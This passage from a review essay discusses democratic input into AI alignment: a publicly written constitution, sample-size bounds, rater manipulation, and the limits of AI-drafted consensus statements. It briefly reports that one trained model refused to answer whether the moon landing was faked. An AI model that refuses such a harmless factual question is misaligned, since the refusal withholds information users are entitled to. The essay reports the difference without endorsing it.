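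*PRISM-X* also partly tests whether raters' scores can be predicted from their characteristics. GPT-4o read each participant's profile and conversations, then ranked the four models as that person might. It named the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Its ranking for the whole group was correct except that it swapped the two tuned models. A predictor trained on people's ratings might do better than a prompted GPT-4o. For now, simulated raters seem good enough to find large differences in average preference, but not to replace particular people or, probably, small minorities.

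### A constitution written by the public

Huang and colleagues, from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, asked the public for principles instead of ratings. They used constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. These judgments replace some of the human feedback in training. Anthropic itself had written the constitution for its Claude models.

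The team recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography. It screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. A March 2023 survey found that only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

Participants proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, starting from 21 examples by the researchers. They submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, leaving 275. Polis divided the participants into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a Polis score that multiplies together each group's agreement rate. They accepted statements from the top of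 the ranking until the set contained 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest accepted score was 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The score is the product of two rates that cannot exceed 1, so every accepted principle needed at least about 72% agreement in each group, and a bare majority was not enough. But a principle could still pass if a quarter of the smaller group, about 9% of all participants, rejected it and everyone else agreed. Those who rejected it could share a serious reason to object.

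Most statements were not very divisive. The team calculated a polarization index, which is 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passed. But people can accept both honesty and kindness as principles and still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict, so a low median doesn't show that Americans agree on what a chatbot should do in difficult cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

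About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The team trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else in training the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
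|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo ratings measure how often raters preferred one model to another. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and the lead was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. Its answers to political survey questions matched American opinion less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The team thinks this is because the model declined to give opinions more often.

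The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose the prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differ. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

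The participants decided which statements had broad support, but the researchers chose the population, the example statements, the moderation rules, the formula and the number of ideas. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no way to report anything. This was sensible, but it meant that participants never voted on whether a future model should report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues describe these choices and published the anonymized data, so others can test whether a different formula or cut-off would have produced a different constitution.

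### From a sample to a population

The judgments of a small group on a few hundred questions have to guide a model's answers to millions of people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model must generalise to new answers, new prompts, and people who never gave feedback.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies the last two as a problem in statistical learning. In the simplest version, every question has a yes-or-no answer. Each label is the answer of a person drawn at random from the population to a question drawn at random, with important questions drawn more often. A policy gives one answer to each question. Its utility is the chance that it matches a random person's view on a random question, but the developer can see only how often it matches the labels in the sample.

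Qiu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, these two figures differ by no more than ε for every available policy if the number of labels is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of policies is. It is the largest number of questions for which the set includes a policy for every possible combination of answers. When the condition holds, the policy that matches the most labels in the sample has a utility within 2ε of the best available.

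The flexibility matters because a developer with many policies to choose from is likely to find one that fits the sample by luck. By a simpler standard bound, about 740 labels are enough to estimate the utility of one fixed policy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 2,100 are enough for 1,000 policies at once. Neither number depends on the size of the population, as in opinion polling. A large neural network can represent so many policies that such a bound would probably require far more labels than anyone collects. These networks often generalise better than the bounds guarantee, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

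More labels reduce only the error due to chance. If the sample contains no one from a certain community, a million more labels from everyone else won't reveal what that community thinks. Nor will more labels reveal what raters think about a type of question that the developer never asks.

Qiu's measure of utility also ignores how the matches are distributed among people. Suppose every question splits the population 60–40 and the policy always follows the majority, so its utility is 60%. If a different 40% lose each time, everyone gets their way on roughly 60% of questions, but if the same 40% lose every time, those people never get their way. The utility is the same in both cases, and if each person answers only one question, it's impossible to tell from the labels which case holds.

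Qiu proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for questions with three or more possible answers. Desirable properties of a rule therefore still conflict when it uses only a sample of preferences, as they do when it uses everyone's full preferences.

### Raters with a reason to lie

Even a perfectly representative sample is of little use if its members misreport what they want, and under almost any voting rule they can sometimes benefit from doing so. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that pick one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, and no voter always gets their favourite among those options, then in some situation a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

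The theorem covers RLHF in the idealized case where the reward model follows Borda's rule and the developer uses the top-scoring answer. In the earlier speed-limit example, the minority could get B instead of A by pretending to prefer B to C. In a majority vote between two answers, by contrast, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less.

The theorem doesn't show that a rater could work out which lie would help, or that one person's lie would have much effect on a trained neural network. One rater's influence depends partly on the size of the panel. InstructGPT's 40 contractors each supplied 2.5% of the labels on average, while a member of a panel of 1,000 would supply 0.1%. Raters also have less incentive to lie if they don't know how the others will vote or which rule applies, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers often can't guarantee that raters won't find out, just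 as they can't rely on secrecy to keep a computer secure.

Ratings give raters a simpler way to manipulate the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6. If the first rater reports honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, they lower it to 4, which is closer to their honest rating. The median is 6 either way, and no rater can move the median closer to their honest rating by lying.

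This protection doesn't extend to choosing between answers by their medians. Suppose three raters score one answer 7, 5 and 3, and another 2, 6 and 4, in that order. The first answer wins, with a median of 5 against 4. The second rater prefers the other answer, and can make it win by changing their score for the first from 5 to 1, which lowers its median to 3.

A developer can remove the incentive to lie by picking one rater at random and using that rater's favourite answer. But for the original five speed-limit raters, this again gives a 60–40 lottery between A and D, so neither compromise can be chosen.

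People can also manipulate who gets counted. In an online vote, two fake accounts have the same effect as the two extra raters who changed the speed-limit majority from A to D. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Baum sees a related problem if AI systems ever have standing, since anyone able to copy them could create enough voters to outnumber humans. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who try to change a society's values or membership so that an AI learns what they want it to learn. Where participants write opinions instead of casting votes, their text can also steer the language model that drafts the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies this weakness and possible defences in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

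## Whether agreement justifies a statement

Suppose a developer has asked the right people and all of them have answered honestly. It is still an open question whether their approval of a statement is a good reason for a language model to make it. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. On contested values, no rater's view has special authority.
2. A statement that everyone concerned can accept imposes no one's view on anyone else.
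3. Measured approval shows acceptance.

On this argument, a model dealing with contested values should favour statements with broad measured approval.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite support the conclusion, because they concern statements that everyone accepts, while the conclusion also covers statements that only most people accept. If four raters in five approve a statement, a model that favours it follows the majority's preference over the fifth rater's. Requiring unanimity would solve this problem, but the system that Bakker and colleagues built often failed to find a statement that everyone in a divided group accepted.

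Alternatively, one could argue that the fifth rater accepts the procedure. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues describe a "meta-consensus", in which people who disagree with an outcome accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. Many people accept election results for this reason. But then the fairness of the procedure justifies the statement, and supporters of a majority vote or a lottery can make the same argument for their procedures.

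### Questions with better and worse answers

Even if no rater has special authority on a question, some answers may be better than others. In the speed-limit discussion that Bakker and colleagues published, one participant wrote that driving faster does not significantly shorten the average journey. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how many people in the group believe it, and five people who share a false belief can unanimously approve a statement that repeats it. Bakker and colleagues didn't train their system for factual accuracy. They reviewed its statements and found them broadly accurate, but warned that some could contain false information.

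A defender can answer that the argument covers only values, and that experts should settle the facts. Tessler and colleagues suggest giving a model a vetted set of balanced sources, so that participants can question the model before they write. This would help, but ratings reflect both values and beliefs about the facts. Raters 4 and 5 may want lower limits everywhere because they think the change would save many lives, and they might side with the majority if they learned that it would save few. A compromise between their view and the majority's would then be partly a compromise about how many lives the change would save.

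Raters can also agree on a statement that may deny someone's rights. For example, five raters who have never been in prison might all approve a statement that prisoners should not vote. The premise about acceptance refers to "everyone concerned" to exclude such cases, so whether it applies depends on whom the developer included. The case is harder when a rater who loses out approves the statement because she has never expected anything better. People also disagree about whether a given question involves rights, so a developer who treats it as an ordinary disagreement about values has already taken a side.

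Some philosophers conclude that approval is the wrong kind of target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences don't capture the content of people's values. Two raters may both give statement C a 5, one because she worries about children crossing the road and the other because he wants to end the argument. The standard theory of rational choice also provides no way to tell which preferences are morally acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. A court interpreter has such a role, and should translate a witness accurately even if everyone in the room would prefer a gentler version.

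*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of the claims that different people have on a system. In the earlier example of the joke about an ethnic minority, ratings alone couldn't distinguish the target's objection from a bigot's. Considering their claims does, because the target has a claim not to be demeaned and the bigot has no comparable claim, however strongly he feels.

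Both proposals still seek agreement, but on the rules a model follows rather than on each statement it makes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. Gabriel and Keeling want principles that come from a fair process and that developers can justify to people with different beliefs about value. It makes more sense to seek agreement on rules, since people can discuss a rule before they know which side it will favour. But general rules are also easier to agree on because they leave the hard cases open, and the same can be true of individual statements.

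### An empty statement that everyone prefers

The speed-limit group rates two more statements. The first is specific: "Cut the limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour and leave all other limits alone." Rater 3 gives it a 4 and the others give it a 5. The second has almost no content: "Speed limits should keep people safe and let them get where they need to go." All five raters give it a 6.

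| Measure | Specific statement | Empty statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Lowest rating | 4 | 6 |
| Product of the ratings | 2,500 | 7,776 |
| Raters who prefer it to the other | 0 | 5 |
| Polis's product across the two camps | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Community Notes score | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The last two rows use the same settings as the earlier examples. Since all five raters prefer the empty statement, the Borda, Copeland and Schulze rules also select it.

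The empty statement wins because it rules nothing out. Rater 1 can read it as support for leaving the limits alone, and rater 4 can read it as support for lowering them everywhere. In a sense it imposes no one's view, as the argument requires. But somebody still has to set the limits. Whoever does will impose a view on the others, and can cite a text they all approved. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in Communications of the ACM, suspects that the Habermas Machine may sometimes produce only "a linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions unchanged.

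An organiser could check for this by asking each rater which of the original proposals, A to D, the statement supports. If rater 1 answers A and rater 4 answers D, they have agreed only on the wording.

The risk grows with the size of the group. Suppose each person has a 95% chance of accepting each commitment in a statement, independently of other people and other commitments. Everyone in a group of five will then accept a statement with one commitment 77% of the time, and one with three commitments 46% of the time. In a group of a hundred, everyone will accept even a single commitment only 0.6% of the time. Real objections aren't independent, but a writer who needs everybody's approval is still more likely to get it by committing to less.

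Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements, although their experiments with small groups produced informative ones. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time until one was left. Residents could inspect the text at every level, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But approving a table's statement doesn't mean approving the text two levels up, so residents would still have to vote on the final version, and some would still object if it were specific.

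A statement can win broad agreement without being vague. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules weighed time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, which many people thought unfair to the elderly. After public consultations with patients, advocates and experts, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Such a formula is about as specific as a collective statement can be. However, the process took 20 years, and the people involved argued with one another at length, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never argued with one another.

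### Questions nobody asked

A group can also agree because nobody raised the question that would have divided it. Raters who all accept lower speed limits in towns might disagree sharply about whether to pay for enforcement with fines or taxes. If the developer never asks about this, the raters will seem to agree more than they do.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the designers and a language model set the agenda for the Habermas Machine experiments. In the earlier study, Bakker and colleagues discarded about one question in six as likely to provoke offensive answers. Palomo Hernández notes that the designers' example questions for the model included one on horoscopes but none on regulating large technology companies. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda.

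Palomo Hernández admits that this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine, since a council or a citizens' assembly could use the same system on its own questions. Screening out offensive questions is also reasonable when researchers are paying strangers to take part. But because of the screening, the published rates of agreement apply only to questions the researchers thought safe to ask, and groups might agree less often on the others.

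Participants may also agree because they feel pressure to conform. The machine's design helps reduce that pressure, because they write and rank in private and don't have to disagree with anyone face to face. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. Still, people may give more weight to a text when they believe it represents their group. Researchers could measure this by showing the same text to some people as the group's statement and to others as one stranger's opinion.

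### Approval of the writing

Raters may approve of even a specific statement because it is well written, as Bakker and colleagues acknowledge about their own system's statements. In the original speed-limit table, C's average rating is only 0.2 points below B's. If better prose raised everyone's rating of C by 0.25 points, C would overtake B even though neither proposal had changed.

People whose opinions the team had silently left out agreed less with the statements but rated their quality almost as highly, which is the best evidence that content matters. Everyone had read the same text, so differences in fluency can't explain the gap in agreement. But the test can't measure how much fluency adds to approval overall, since good prose may have raised both groups' ratings equally. In a direct test, one writer would state the same proposal once well and once badly, each half of the raters would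 read a different version, and the researchers would compare how much each half agreed with the proposal.

Fluency can also affect whose views shape the statement. Bakker and colleagues warn that if people treat quality as a sign that they should agree, confident or authoritative participants may gain influence over the consensus. Tessler and colleagues add that the model predicting each person's ranking may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They propose letting participants see and correct the predictions. This would help people who check, but few users of the Habermolt website corrected the agents that represented them.

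Trust in the writer may also matter. Sætra worries that people who see the machine as more neutral than a human mediator may examine the substance of its statements less critically. He also notes that people may judge identical statements differently depending on whether a machine or a person wrote them.

The most serious doubt about measured approval is that participants faced no consequences for giving it. Someone who clicks "somewhat agree" in a paid online study doesn't have to live under the policy or defend it to her neighbours. Tessler and colleagues list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. Until someone tests this, high ratings are better evidence that a text is worth putting to a group than that the group has accepted it.

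### Deliberation that ends in disagreement

Many theorists of democracy object to consensus as a goal. Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions get their legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Palomo Hernández thinks the Habermas Machine's designers misread the philosopher Habermas. In his account, Habermas requires participants to be open to agreement but doesn't require them to reach it. Without that openness, they would only be trying to impose their positions on one another. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable".

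On this view, disagreement is useful because people improve their beliefs by having to answer objections, so a process that ends with a clearer dispute may have succeeded. Any decision also has to stay open to challenge, since the people who made it may have been wrong. Political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe go further and regard conflict as a permanent part of politics that no procedure should try to remove.

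Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine's process isn't deliberation, because participants write opinions and judge statements but never answer one another. In his view, deliberation should give people a chance to reconsider what they want, whereas the system takes their preferences as given and looks for a text that fits them.

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but raises concerns about the nature of the agreement that a consensus generator produces, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into it. Revel and Pénigaud claim that a population has no single collective will to be measured. Polls, votes and AI summaries each give a reasonable but fallible picture, and a different procedure would give another. They therefore don't want AI summaries to bind a group, and they warn against using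 them to justify decisions that leaders have already made. Bakker and colleagues similarly warned that officials might present a consensus statement as unanimous and use it to defend an unwarranted policy.

Tessler and colleagues answer several of these points in a 2026 article, though not in reply to these critics. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A statement of common ground can therefore describe both what a group agrees on and what it disagrees on, and so prepare for a vote or a negotiation. The machine's texts are proposals that participants can criticise, revise or reject. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, and say that nobody yet knows whether a good proposal requires them.

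This is a good answer to Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine has failed whenever it doesn't produce an agreement. A council would learn a lot from the statement "We all want safer streets near schools, but two of us want lower limits everywhere and three of us don't." All five raters could endorse it, because it is true. But they could also endorse the empty statement about safety and convenience, and a system that selects drafts by predicted endorsement doesn't consider which statement is more informative. Tessler and colleagues describe what a statement may contain, but their selection rule doesn't reward drafts for containing it.

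*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 design proposal, would change the rule. Every draft would have to include a line naming the value conflicts that remain. A draft would gain points for covering the main clusters of opinion and including minority views, and lose points for leaving out important criticisms. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them. An empty statement should score badly on most of this. However, the proposal measures coverage by embedding similarity, which can miss a "not", so a statement could get credit for covering a view that it rejects. Nobody has yet tested the design with a real group.

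### Help that comes before the discussion

AI can also help a group without writing its conclusion. Revel and Pénigaud proposed tools that prompt people to reflect on their own views. Li, Qian and colleagues, with Revel as a senior author, tested the idea in an experiment with 1,173 people in the United States (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026).

Participants read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. It helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine an opponent's reasoning. Others answered similar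 questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Finally, everyone discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

The team scored the discussions on an established index of deliberative quality, which includes how well people justify their claims and how they treat counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Among these, chatbot groups scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than video groups. In the 88 groups without opposing views, preparation made no detectable difference.

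The scoring has two weaknesses. The same language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may favor the style of argument it had encouraged. This is less of a worry because the team compared the scores with another model's, had people check 108 messages, and reports good agreement. The index also counts efforts to build consensus as one of its seven dimensions, so it is partly based on the goal that the critics dispute. That dimension probably doesn't explain the whole result, because justification and respect for counterarguments rose by similar amounts. However, none of the three increases over the video groups was significant on its own.

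The chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people towards particular conclusions. Between the briefing and the end of the discussion, participants who used the chatbot moved by an average of 0.73 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.76 for those who wrote and 0.79 for those who watched the video. The direction of movement didn't differ either. The chatbot did lead more people to reconsider early, with 30% of its users changing their rating of the policy during the preparation, compared with 23% of the writing group and 17% of the video group. The video group caught up during the discussion.

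Li and colleagues also measured some of what Sætra found missing from the Habermas Machine study. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for people on the other side, and a better understanding of their reasons, than people who had reflected in writing. The differences were small, at 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations. After the discussion, only the difference in empathy remained significant. Reflecting in writing left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did, so time to reflect isn't enough to make people more moderate.

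Opinions within the groups still converged, although nobody gave them a statement to agree on. The gap between a group's two most distant members narrowed by 0.56 points during discussions that followed the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to build a deeper consensus. But they tested each change separately, which doesn't establish that the three differ, and people who had only watched a video also moved closer together during discussion.
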